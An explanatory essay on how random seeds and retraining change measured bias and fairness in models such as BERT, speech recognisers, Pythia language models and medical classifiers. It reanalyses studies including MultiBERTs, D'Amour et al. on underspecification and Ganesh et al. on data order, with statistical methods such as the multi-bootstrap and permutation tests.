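The correlation fell in all four comparisons, which is some evidence against pure luck. But each row describes a single pretrained model. For augmentation, the researchers pretrained from scratch, so the new model differs from the released one in its seed as well as its training text. For dropout, they trained the released model further with several combinations of dropout rates and reported the one with the lowest correlations. The lowest of several scores is usually low partly by chance, so repeating the training with the same rates would probably give a correlation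 above 0.10.

In one experiment, the researchers continued training BERT on text in which they had replaced first names beginning with A to M. They then counted, per template sentence, how many of the words the model filled in depended on whether the name was male or female. When the replacement names had a random gender, the count for A to M names fell from 3.9 to 1.2. In a control where every replacement had the same gender as the original, the count still fell to 2.5, so about half of the drop occurred without any change of gender. For N to Z names, which the researchers had left alone, random-gender replacement lowered the count only from 2.5 to 2.0.

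### Claims about a model and claims about a procedure

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) distinguishes a particular trained model from the procedure that produced it. "This copy of BERT has a pronoun correlation of 0.25" is a claim about one model, which anyone can check by testing that copy again. A company that intends to deploy the copy may need nothing more. "Augmentation lowers the pronoun correlation" is a claim about a procedure and implies that other people who use augmentation in their own training runs can expect a reduction, so evidence for it has to come from several runs.

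To collect such evidence, Sellam and colleagues pretrained the base-size BERT 25 times, with a new seed each time, and released all 25 models. They trained five pronoun classifiers on top of each model, leaving the pretrained weights unchanged. Accuracy on the Winogender sentences was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. This is not comparable to the figures of about 0.9 in the table above, which are for ordinary text. The gendered correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

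The classifiers' own seeds might have caused this spread, so the researchers averaged the five scores for each pretraining. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with only 0.05 for averages of five scores picked at random regardless of pretraining. Most of the variation must therefore come from pretraining. The estimate from the hundred-model experiment, which used only five pretrainings, was lower, at 26%. To check further, the researchers trained 25 more classifiers on each of five pretrainings. One pretraining averaged 0.37 and another 0.57 (p = 0.009), although they chose this pair after seeing that one of the five stood out.

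With a standard deviation of 0.11, two pretrainings by the same procedure typically differ by about 0.12. Webster and colleagues measured a fall of 0.12 in BERT Large after augmentation. The large model may vary less than the base model, but judging by these figures, a new seed alone would often produce a change of that size.

### How the multi-bootstrap works

Testing 25 models is not enough by itself, because the test is also a sample. Winogender covers 60 occupations, and another 60 would have given somewhat different correlations. Sellam and colleagues designed a method, the multi-bootstrap, that takes both sources of chance into account. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly drawing new samples from the one at hand. For the pronoun test it works as follows:

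1. Arrange the results in a grid with one row for each occupation and one column for each pretraining, averaging over the five classifiers.
2. Draw 60 occupations at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Draw 25 pretrainings in the same way.
3. Compute the gendered correlation of each drawn pretraining on the drawn occupations, and average the 25 results.
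4. Repeat the draw 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 averages estimates the uncertainty of the original average.

In large samples the two sources of uncertainty simply add up. The variance of the average is approximately

(variance between seeds) / (number of seeds) + (variance between test items) / (number of test items).

Training more models shrinks only the first term. However many pretrainings a laboratory can afford, the uncertainty from having just 60 occupations remains.

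A comparison of two procedures can be paired or unpaired. It can be paired when the intervention starts from existing models, so that each pretraining has a score before and after. Each draw then uses the same pretrainings and occupations for both scores. Suppose the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.4 for one pretraining and from 0.3 to 0.15 for another. Both improved, although the first still has a higher correlation after the intervention than the second had before it. Pairing compares each model with itself, so these standing differences between models largely cancel out. In an unpaired comparison, the two groups of models share no pretraining. Each draw picks seeds for the two groups separately, so an unusual seed in one group has no counterpart in the other to offset it.

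The p-value is the share of draws in which the intervention failed to lower the correlation. Sellam and colleagues prove that the method is valid in large samples for measures that are averages over test items, such as accuracy. They only conjecture that it is also valid for measures that are not such averages, including correlations.

### What 25 pretrainings revealed about augmentation

For the paired comparison, the researchers trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns. The average correlation fell by 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), while accuracy hardly changed, from 62.6% to 62.3%. Individual treated models had correlations between 0.0 and 0.4, which overlaps with the untreated range of 0.1 to 0.7. Someone who compared one untreated model with one treated model from a different pretraining run could easily have concluded that augmentation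 has no effect on bias, or even increases it.

This is much better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. However, the untreated models were not trained for 50,000 extra steps on ordinary text, so we can't separate the effect of the swapped pronouns from any effect of longer training. The experiment with replaced names suggests that the effect of longer training is worth checking.

The researchers then pretrained 25 more models from scratch on augmented text to test whether augmenting from the start works better than augmenting at the end. Because these were new pretraining runs, the comparison had to be unpaired.

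| What each draw resamples | Difference in correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

Each of the three p-values tests a different claim. Resampling only the seeds tests whether full augmentation does better on these 60 occupations, and the evidence that it does is strong. Resampling only the occupations tests whether these particular models would also differ on other occupations. A general recommendation to augment from the beginning has to hold for both new models and new occupations, and a p-value of 0.132 is weak evidence for that. Pretraining more models would not have helped much, because the p-value is still 0.053 when the seeds contribute no uncertainty. Testing more occupations would have been more useful and much cheaper.

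### Six seeds of a speech recogniser

Seeds also matter when a developer adapts a released model instead of pretraining one. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) studied this in speech recognition, where researchers usually report gaps between speaker groups for a single trained system. The usual margin of error comes from resampling the test recordings, so it leaves out variation between training runs.

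Their system, Granite-Speech-2B, passes audio through a small connecting network to a language model. The connecting network compresses ten seconds of speech into between 63 and 168 units, depending on a setting. Stronger compression discards more detail, which should hurt most on speech the system already handles badly, so the researchers compared the effect of the seed with the effect of compression. They fine-tuned the system on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using one seed at five compression levels, six seeds at the standard level, and some other combinations of level and seed. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and which values dropout randomly set to zero.

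On held-out audiobook recordings, the six seeds differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate (the number of wrong words as a percentage of the words spoken). On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest error there.

The main fairness test used Fair-Speech, 26,471 recordings with details of the speakers' ethnicity, gender, age and background. The system made the most errors on Black speakers at every compression level. For this group, error rates across the six seeds spanned 4.68 points, while the usual 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. The span is 2.7 times the interval, but this ratio probably understates how much more the results vary with training than with sampling. Six draws from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and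 a 95% interval covers 3.9, so the standard deviation from training is roughly four times the one from sampling.

Ginjala and colleagues then compared the effects of seed and compression on 30 measurements, five measures of disparity for each of six ways of grouping speakers. The seed produced a larger standard deviation than compression in 23 of them, but the same few runs supply all the measurements, so these 23 results are not independent. Their main measure was the gap between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in this measure and compression explained 8.3%. For the same kind of gap by gender and age, compression explained 87.5% and 90.8% of the variation.

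Some of the variation between seeds reflects overall accuracy more than fairness. The largest seed effect in the study was on the ratio between the worst-served and best-served accent groups, but this ratio correlated at 0.94 with the overall error rate. Once the researchers adjusted for overall error, only 4% of its variance between seeds remained. The ethnicity gap kept 81% of its variance after the same adjustment, so the seed seems to change how the system distributes errors between ethnic groups.

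The result depends heavily on the training data. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed had a larger effect than compression in only 6 of the 30 measurements, and the two effects on the ethnicity gap were almost equal. But going from 100 to 460 hours had increased the spread between seeds, so more data does not always help. The study covers one family of models, in English, with much less training data than a commercial developer would use.

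Ginjala and colleagues use the spread between seeds to derive a rule for reading published comparisons. At 460 hours, the ethnicity gap has a standard deviation of 0.108 between seeds. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and 95% of such differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. So two systems with one run each must differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × 0.108, or 0.30, before the difference exceeds what seeds alone would usually produce. This threshold is imprecise because the standard deviation is estimated from only six runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.73, and the researchers describe their figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

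### Bias scores from repeated runs of generative models

Few developers of text-generating models, the kind behind current chatbots, have released repeated pretrainings. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide the broadest public set, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They stopped at 410 million because of the cost. They also mention that another group trained a model with 7 billion weights ten times but has not released the runs.

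General performance was mostly consistent between seeds, except at the largest size, where the training error jumped for seeds 3 and 4 and the finished models did worse than the rest. Scores on gender-bias tests varied widely at every size. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from small tests and badly written items rather than real differences in bias.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured the ten largest of these models on StereoSet and on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. They conclude that some kinds of bias vary substantially with the seed, and give physical appearance as the example. As a check, the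 last column of the table below gives the standard deviation that coin tosses would produce, calculated as for BERT's StereoSet scores but with the coin weighted to match the average score.

| Test | Items | Average score | Range across seeds | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard deviation from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,677 | 51.3 | 3.94 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
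| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 320 | 58.5 | 4.38 | 1.31 | 2.75 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 72 | 57.1 | 19.44 | 5.91 | 5.83 |
| StereoSet, all | 2,106 | 58.3 | 2.94 | 0.84 | 1.07 |

None of the spreads is noticeably larger than coin tosses would produce. The 19.44-point range for physical appearance is a difference of only 14 sentence pairs out of 72. The figures therefore fit van der Wal and colleagues' suspicion at least as well as the conclusion that seeds change the models' biases. They do not rule out real differences, because the coin-toss figure is again an upper limit on the noise.

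In the same data, seed 3 scored closest to 50 on CrowS-Pairs (50.1) and seed 4 scored closest on StereoSet (56.6), but these were the only two runs in which training became unstable. A developer who picked the least biased of the ten models on either test would have picked a defective one, since a model that has learned less can also score closer to 50. Without those two runs, the range on CrowS-Pairs shrinks from 3.9 to 2.0 points. Yahia and colleagues also advise against choosing seeds to reduce bias, because the best seed differs between tests and changes during training.

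They also compared 25 training-data recipes, using models with about a billion weights and one seed per recipe. Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by an automatic quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 for another. They infer that the effect of filtering depends on the collection. If these models vary as much between seeds as the smaller ones, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The seed alone could then easily explain the drop of 1.85. The rise of 3.70 is a little over two standard deviations, which is suggestive for a single comparison but weaker evidence when there are 25 recipes to compare.

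### The cost of repetition

One pretraining of the base-size BERT took Sellam and colleagues four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. The 25 original models and the 25 they pretrained on augmented text took about 86,000 chip-hours in total. Extending a model by 50,000 steps takes a fortieth of the compute of a pretraining, so extending all 25 existing models took less compute than one new pretraining. Once somebody has released a set of repeated runs, a paired study is more sensitive than one that pretrains new models, and it takes far less compute.

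A standard formula gives the number of runs that an unpaired study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, each group needs about

15.7 × σ² / d²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With a σ of 0.11 and a true difference of 0.12, which is the size of the drop that Webster and colleagues reported for BERT Large, this comes to 14 pretrainings in each group, even if the test had unlimited occupations. For the base-size model that would take about 48,000 chip-hours.

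Most researchers cannot train larger models that many times. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for nearly all its experiments, because those with 3 billion weights alone used about a trillion words and word fragments of training text. It repeats the most important configuration with three seeds. The method's average gain was stable, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have suggested either a benefit or a harm. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in ordinary benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights. These differences persisted when only the starting weights varied.

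### What a single run can support

A researcher with one trained model can still make claims about that model, with a margin of error for the choice of test items. For a deployed system, these are often the claims that matter, because people use that particular model and not an average of the models that other seeds would have produced. The researcher can also measure how an intervention changed that model, provided that the before and after versions share the same pretraining.

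Comparing a single older model with a procedure that others can repeat needs more care. Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the repeated procedure and reporting where the single model falls. They did this with the original BERT, for which only one pretraining run exists at each size. On a reading comprehension test, their 25 models scored on average between 1.9 and 2.9 points higher than the original. The original model is therefore worse at this test than a typical model from their procedure. The comparison can't show whether the original procedure was also worse, because the released model may have come from an unlucky run.

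Developers who can't afford to repeat pretraining can often repeat fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeated it with three seeds to test language models for cognitive biases, which here means human-like errors of judgement, not social stereotypes. Some seeds produced almost no bias where others produced a good deal, but the three-seed average correlated strongly with the scores of a fully fine-tuned model. Repeating fine-tuning still doesn't capture the variation from pretraining, which was the larger of the two in the MultiBERTs experiment.

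The remaining option is to use an estimate of the spread from a similar pipeline, as in the calculations above for BERT Large and the 25 data recipes. Ginjala and colleagues warn against relying on this. In their system, detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups required five seeds with 460 hours of training data but one seed with 960 hours.

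## Medical models that agree on average and differ by skin type, camera or population

Medical classifiers often have to work on patients or equipment that rarely appear in the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues retrained two medical imaging research systems, one for skin conditions and one for diabetic eye disease. For both, they took Inception-V4, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on medical images. They made ten versions of each system that differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning.

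### Skin conditions and skin type

The first system predicts the most likely skin condition from a photograph. The researchers compared its accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, very fair skin that always burns in the sun, to type VI, the darkest skin. Some conditions look different on darker skin, and earlier research has linked this to disparities in care. D'Amour and Heller acknowledge that some skin type labels may be wrong because trained laypeople estimated them from photographs.

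Overall accuracy was stable across the ten models, but accuracy within some skin types varied more, especially types II and IV. Some of this variation is sampling noise. If the models' errors fell independently on individual examples, the standard deviation of accuracy between models would be about 2.3 times as large for type IV (798 examples) as for the whole test set (roughly 4,070), and about six times as large for type V (109 examples).

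The researchers used a permutation test to check whether group size alone could explain the spread. For type IV, it works as follows:

1. Compute each model's accuracy on the 798 examples of type IV, and take the variance of the ten results.
2. Shuffle the skin-type labels across the test set, so that 798 random examples carry the label "type IV". The models' answers stay the same.
3. Compute the variance of the ten accuracies on this random group.
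4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the variance is at least as large as the real one.

| Skin type | Examples | p-value | p-value corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 | 1 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 | 1 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 | 1 |

Only type IV has a low p-value, and it is not significant after correction for multiple tests. If skin type made no difference, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time (1 − 0.97⁴). The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. One could argue for counting only two tests, since the researchers expected type III to behave like the whole test set and considered type V too small to assess. Type IV's corrected p-value would then be 0.06, still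 above the usual threshold of 0.05.

D'Amour and colleagues call these results "exploratory". They write that the variation in type IV "seems to be more systematic" and recommend paying special attention to skin type. But they introduce the experiment by stating without qualification that performance across skin types is sensitive to underspecification. D'Amour and Heller leave out the p-values when they report the variation to a general audience, so their readers would probably think the evidence is stronger than it is.

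Even a much lower p-value would have two possible explanations. Some models may be better than others at type IV skin, or the type IV photographs may include more borderline cases, on which any two models often disagree. A random group would contain fewer such cases, so it would show less variance even if no model were better at type IV in general. Testing on many more type IV photographs would help tell these explanations apart, because the spread from borderline cases would shrink while a real difference between models would remain.

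The high p-values do not show that accuracy is stable for the other types either. With only ten models, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The four groups in the table leave only about 100 examples for types I and VI combined, and the researchers report no test for either. The experiment therefore provides almost no information about type VI, the darkest skin.

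### A camera the retinal models had not seen

The second system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The training images came from the United States and India and from four types of camera. The researchers stress-tested the system on 287 images from a fifth type. Cameras differ between clinics, and such systems are partly meant to support clinics with too few doctors. If a model works badly with the cameras in those clinics, their patients get worse diagnoses.

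The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten models' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set of 3,712 images, and more than on most of the familiar cameras taken separately. Their standard deviation was higher on the new camera than on the standard test set by 2.47 times the standard error of the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). The researchers estimated standard errors with the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time and measures how much the result changes.

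This is one comparison instead of four, and its p-value is lower, but it tests whether the two standard deviations are equal, when chance alone would make the one from the smaller test set larger. If sampling noise were the only source of variation, the standard deviation on 287 images would be about 3.6 times the one on 3,712 images (√(3,712/287)). Jackknife standard errors describe the uncertainty of each standard deviation but do not remove this bias. The researchers could have avoided it by comparing the new camera with random sets of 287 standard images, as they did for skin type.

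D'Amour and colleagues also compared the calibration of two of the ten models. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the images to which it assigns a 30% risk show the disease. The two models' calibration curves nearly coincided on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly separated on the new one. A clinic that has the new camera and refers every patient above a fixed risk could therefore refer quite different numbers of people depending on the seed. These two models are only one of 45 possible pairs, so such large differences may be uncommon. Still, the curves separated only on the new camera, which is hard to attribute to noise and makes the camera result more convincing than the one for skin type.

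### Genetic scores without a neural network

Models simpler than deep networks can also be underspecified. A polygenic score predicts a trait from a weighted sum of genetic variants, usually with a linear model. D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to build such scores for the fluid pressure inside the eye, which doctors use to assess glaucoma risk.

People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so many variants carry almost the same information, like the two features that always agreed in the hiring example. The researchers found 4,054 variants associated with eye pressure and grouped them into 129 clusters of closely correlated ones. Geneticists commonly keep one variant from each cluster, and the researchers made this selection in 1,000 different ways, once with the standard rule in PLINK, a widely used genetics program, and 999 times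 at random. For each selection, they fitted a linear model to data from 82,309 people, using the 129 variants, age, sex and body mass index.

They then tested every model on 9,662 other British people and on 14,898 people they labelled "non-British", based on genetic distance rather than nationality. They summarised each person's genetic variation in ten dimensions, found the median position of participants who described themselves as British, and counted anyone beyond a set distance from that point as "non-British".

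All 1,000 models were about equally accurate in the British test group. In the "non-British" group, errors were larger and varied far more between models. The rank correlation between the models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20). PLINK's selection did slightly better than the random selections in the British group but no better in the "non-British" group. Most models still predicted better than age, sex and body mass index alone, though by very different amounts.

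The correlation is low partly because the models hardly differed in the British group, as with the hundred BERT models. A developer who tests only on British people cannot tell which selection will work best elsewhere. The "non-British" group is about one and a half times the size of the British test group, so a smaller sample can't explain its wider spread. A more likely explanation is that many of the selected variants do not affect eye pressure themselves. They help predict it only because people inherit them together with a variant that does, and how often this happens differs between populations.

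Once the developer has chosen the variants, this kind of regression has a single best solution, so the random seed makes no difference. The underspecification comes from the choice of variants. Someone who checked this pipeline by retraining with new seeds would get identical models and might wrongly conclude that it was not underspecified.

The average error also rose in the "non-British" group, so choosing better variants would not solve the whole problem. Over three quarters of the participants in widely used genetic studies have European ancestry, compared with less than a quarter of the world's population. Better predictions for people of other ancestries probably require data from more of them.

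### Hospital routines as a cue

Models can also depend to different degrees on a hospital's routines. D'Amour and colleagues studied a system that predicts acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition with a blood test for creatinine. Most patients have this test in the morning as part of a routine panel, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests later in the day. The time of a test therefore helps predict risk, but only while the hospital keeps the same routine.

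The researchers compared two models that differed only in their random seed. They altered the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. When early-morning measurements appeared to come from the afternoon, 1,794 decisions changed in one model and 1,970 in the other, but only 526 of these changes were the same. Each total is about half a percent of the roughly 333,000 early-morning measurements, so the effect on overall performance is small, but the seed largely determined which decisions changed.

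In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day performed no worse on ordinary test data. But a small classifier attached to that model could still infer the time of day from the other features with 85% accuracy, so leaving it out did not remove the information.

### A thousand seeds and few minority patients

Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, examined demographic gaps with far more retraining. They used MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. They fine-tuned a version of BERT already trained on clinical text to predict death in hospital from the notes of the first 48 hours, and to identify each of 25 medical conditions. They used 1,000 pairs of seeds, in which one seed set the starting weights and the other set the order of the data.

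Some seeds produced models that performed poorly overall, so the researchers looked only at models whose AUC was within 0.01 of the best on the validation set, the data reserved for choosing between models. This narrowed the gaps between groups, but the difference between each group's AUC and the overall AUC still varied widely among the remaining models, especially for minority groups.

Those groups were very small. The test set for predicting death contained 1,860 White patients, 226 Black patients, 84 Hispanic patients and 49 Asian patients. If five of the 49 Asian patients died, each death would account for a fifth of the group's AUC. Ranking one of the five as the least likely to die instead of the most likely would lower that AUC by 0.2, which is twenty times the tolerance the researchers used for overall performance.

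Amir and colleagues tested the effect of group size by cutting every group to the size of the smallest. The results for White patients then varied about as much as those for minorities. The researchers also compared each model's gaps on the validation set with its gaps on the test set, and found little or no correlation in most tasks. Choosing seeds by rules that rewarded small gaps brought no statistically significant improvement. They conclude that small samples explain much of the variation, and describe the seed as changing "apparent" fairness.

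These results do not rule out real differences between seeds. The minority groups in the validation set were about as small as those in the test set, with only 62 Asian patients for the mortality task, and noise in both sets would hide all but a strong relation between the validation and test gaps. It is clearer that a developer who picks the seed with the smallest gap on data like these can't expect the gap to stay small for new patients.

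### Evidence from more recent studies

*Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* is one of the few studies that combine repeated training with patients from an underrepresented population. It compares two systems that outline brain tumours on scans, and tests them on BraTS-Africa, a collection of scans from African hospitals. One system first uses a detector to locate the tumour. For the tumour core, changing only the detector's seed changed the results by as much as switching systems did. For the whole tumour, changing the seed had a far smaller effect than switching systems. Comparing one run of each system could therefore easily have picked the wrong system for the core, but probably not for the whole tumour.

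Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured disagreement about individual images instead of groups. They trained 1,500 classifiers on medical images such as X-rays and ultrasound scans, in sets of 50. The models within each set differed only in the starting weights of their last layer. They counted a prediction as unstable unless all 50 models agreed. The share of unstable predictions ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Because a single differing model makes a prediction unstable, any two models disagree on a smaller share of images.

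The same study offers some evidence that better models reduce the problem. On breast ultrasound, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* collects standard deviations between runs from several medical imaging tasks. They range from 0.2 to 2.4 points, and the paper's simulations use 1 point as a typical value. At that value, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so one system has to lead by about 2.3 points to keep the chance of a wrong ranking below 5%, even with unlimited test cases. The paper suggests that the problem may be worse within subgroups but does not test this.

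Some studies report much larger variation in subgroups but don't isolate the effect of training. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* tests a method for reducing differences between age groups in recall, the share of people with diabetes whom the model identifies. Before the intervention, recall for people over 50 ranged from 0.56 to 1.00 across five seeds, though the group was small and the split between training and test data also changed. The intervention reduced the average gap in recall from 32.8 to 30.3 points, but the gap's standard deviation between seeds was over 27 points, which makes a 2.5-point improvement far too small to establish with five runs.

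Other work compares different kinds of model. *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* finds that algorithms with similar overall AUCs gave different predictions for individuals and subgroups among covid-19 patients in Brazilian hospitals. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, with a logistic regression for predicting death in intensive care. The records came from a Boston hospital and 208 other US hospitals.

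Adu Bonsu examined 158 subgroups. With that many tests at the 5% level, about eight would show a difference by chance even if no real differences existed, so the study adjusts for the number of tests. Nine subgroups had a difference in AUC clearly above a minimum set in advance, but only the broad group of patients with cardiac diagnoses was large enough for a reliable result. The logistic regression's overall AUC was also 0.049 below the best model's, more than the study's tolerance of 0.02. The two models were therefore not equally good, and some of their disagreement may reflect the logistic regression's weaker performance.

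Retraining can also leave disparities in place. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* takes a model that predicts prolonged opioid use and examines it in a health system other than the one that supplied its original data. Retraining improved overall AUC, but some groups, including Hispanic patients and patients with other severe illnesses, still benefited less from the model. This disparity looks more like a structural failure than an effect of the random seed.

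### What medical standards ask for

Medical researchers still publish results from single runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* states that all its figures come from one training run with unrecorded seeds, and that the seed alone could account for its 0.02 improvement in a score for outlining tumours. It presents its analysis of which predictions to withhold as more reliable, since that analysis concerns only the one trained model. *Beyond Accuracy*, a comparison of models for glaucoma screening, found noticeable variation between seeds and recommends reporting repeated runs.

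External validation means testing a finished model on data from another source. D'Amour and Heller note that it has long been part of STARD and TRIPOD, the guidelines for reporting studies of diagnostic tests and prediction models, and that newer versions for AI emphasise it further. They add that medical device regulation in the United States and the European Union involves risk management, clinical validation and outside review. They do not list repeated training among the requirements.

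External validation could have revealed that a retinal model worked badly on the new camera, if the validation data had included images from that camera. But the result applies only to the model the researchers tested. If the manufacturer later retrains it, even on the same data, the new version needs its own validation.

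## Why fairness gaps move when a network is retrained

Retraining a network on the same data changes only the chance elements of training, yet its fairness gaps can move by several percentage points. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated which chance elements matter most and why they affect some groups more than others. (Ganesh later led the review of multiplicity as well.)

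### Fifty runs of an income classifier

Their main dataset, ACSIncome, describes 195,665 Californians by ten features such as age, education and occupation. The network predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers repeated the experiments on a larger dataset, where the network predicts whether people have a job. They also used CelebA, which contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs, to train the network to detect smiles. On all three datasets, they compared women with men.

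The network was small, with a single hidden layer of 64 units. It updated its weights after each batch of 128 examples and trained for 300 epochs, or full passes through the training data. The split into training, validation and test data stayed the same throughout.

The fairness measure, average odds, is the mean of the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate. Suppose a model identifies 80% of high-earning men and 70% of high-earning women, and wrongly predicts a high income for 12% of the other men and 8% of the other women. The gaps are 10 and 4 points, so the average odds value is 7 points. Across 50 runs on the income data, Ganesh and colleagues found values from roughly 6 to 9 points. The F1 score, which reflects how many high earners the model finds and how often it is right when it predicts a high income, stayed between about 79% and 80%.

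### Starting weights and the order of the data

Training shuffles the examples before every epoch. Ganesh and colleagues used one seed for the shuffling and another for the starting weights, and trained 50 networks under each of three conditions. Average odds varied as widely when only the data order changed as when both seeds changed, but much less when only the starting weights changed.

The researchers also followed average odds from epoch 100, by which time accuracy had levelled off, to epoch 300. When runs shared a data order but had different starting weights, their average odds rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. For runs with the same starting weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The other two datasets gave similar contrasts, 0.89 against 0.01 and 0.92 against 0.01. Heavy dropout, at a rate of 30%, reduced the contrast to 0.80 against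 0.13.

Average odds changed considerably even from one epoch to the next within a single run, and did not stabilize when the researchers extended a run to 3,000 epochs. They therefore propose measuring the gap after each of the last 50 epochs of one run instead of training 50 networks. They compared 200 epochs of one run with the final results of 200 runs and found no significant difference between the two distributions (p = 0.71), though with samples of this size the test could miss a moderate difference. Measuring a single run would also miss any differences between whole runs, such as those caused by different BERT pretrainings.

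Other research contradicts the idea that data order matters most. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that all sources of chance had similar effects on how much trained models differed. Jordan trained an image classifier 4,000 times under each of several conditions. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when everything varied. If data order mattered most, as Ganesh and colleagues claim, the first figure should have been much smaller.

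The step size may explain part of this disagreement. Jordan reduced it gradually to zero, so the last batches could hardly change his networks. Ganesh and colleagues report a single step size, and their fairness gaps were still fluctuating at the end of training. The networks and the measures also differed. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) report in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny disturbances at the very start of training make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that later disturbances have a rapidly diminishing effect. Data order probably dominates in small networks trained at a constant step size, but not in general.

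### Why small groups are less stable

In the income data, women who earn more than $50,000 are the smallest of the four groups defined by gender and income. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people in each group whose prediction changed at least once after epoch 100. That share was almost twice as high among high-earning women as in any other group, and the smaller the group, the higher the share. The smallest group was also the least stable in the other two datasets.

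A small test group would make this share less precise but would not raise it, so small numbers in the test data do not fully explain the pattern. One explanation is the makeup of the training batches. A group that makes up 10% of the data contributes about 13 people to a batch of 128, with a standard deviation of 3.4, or about a quarter of the average. A group that makes up 40% contributes about 51, with a standard deviation of 5.5, or about a ninth of the average. The smaller group's influence on the weights therefore varies more from batch to batch, relative to its size.

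Rarity may not be the only cause. If the ten features do not separate high-earning women well from other women, many high-earning women will score close to the cut-off, where a slight change in the weights reverses the prediction. Ganesh and colleagues did find more uncertain predictions in this group, but we would expect that under either explanation.

### Shifting the gap in one epoch

If the latest batches matter most, training different networks on the same latest batches should make their fairness gaps more similar. To test this, the researchers took 1,000 networks saved at various points in 50 training runs and trained them all on one sequence of batches. The longer the shared sequence, the more similar the gaps became, and a full epoch of 1,070 batches removed much of the spread. When the sequence came from the end of an epoch that had produced an especially small gap on the validation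 data, all the networks moved towards a small gap on the test data. Sequences from epochs with especially large gaps moved them towards a large one.

The researchers then designed their own orders for the training examples. They filled the last batches of an epoch with a chosen ratio of high to low earners among women and moved the leftover examples to the beginning, so the network still trained on every example exactly once. One epoch that ended with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women reduced the gap about as much as established methods for reducing bias. An epoch that ended with three low earners for every high earner widened it, even in networks trained with those methods. Overall performance changed little.

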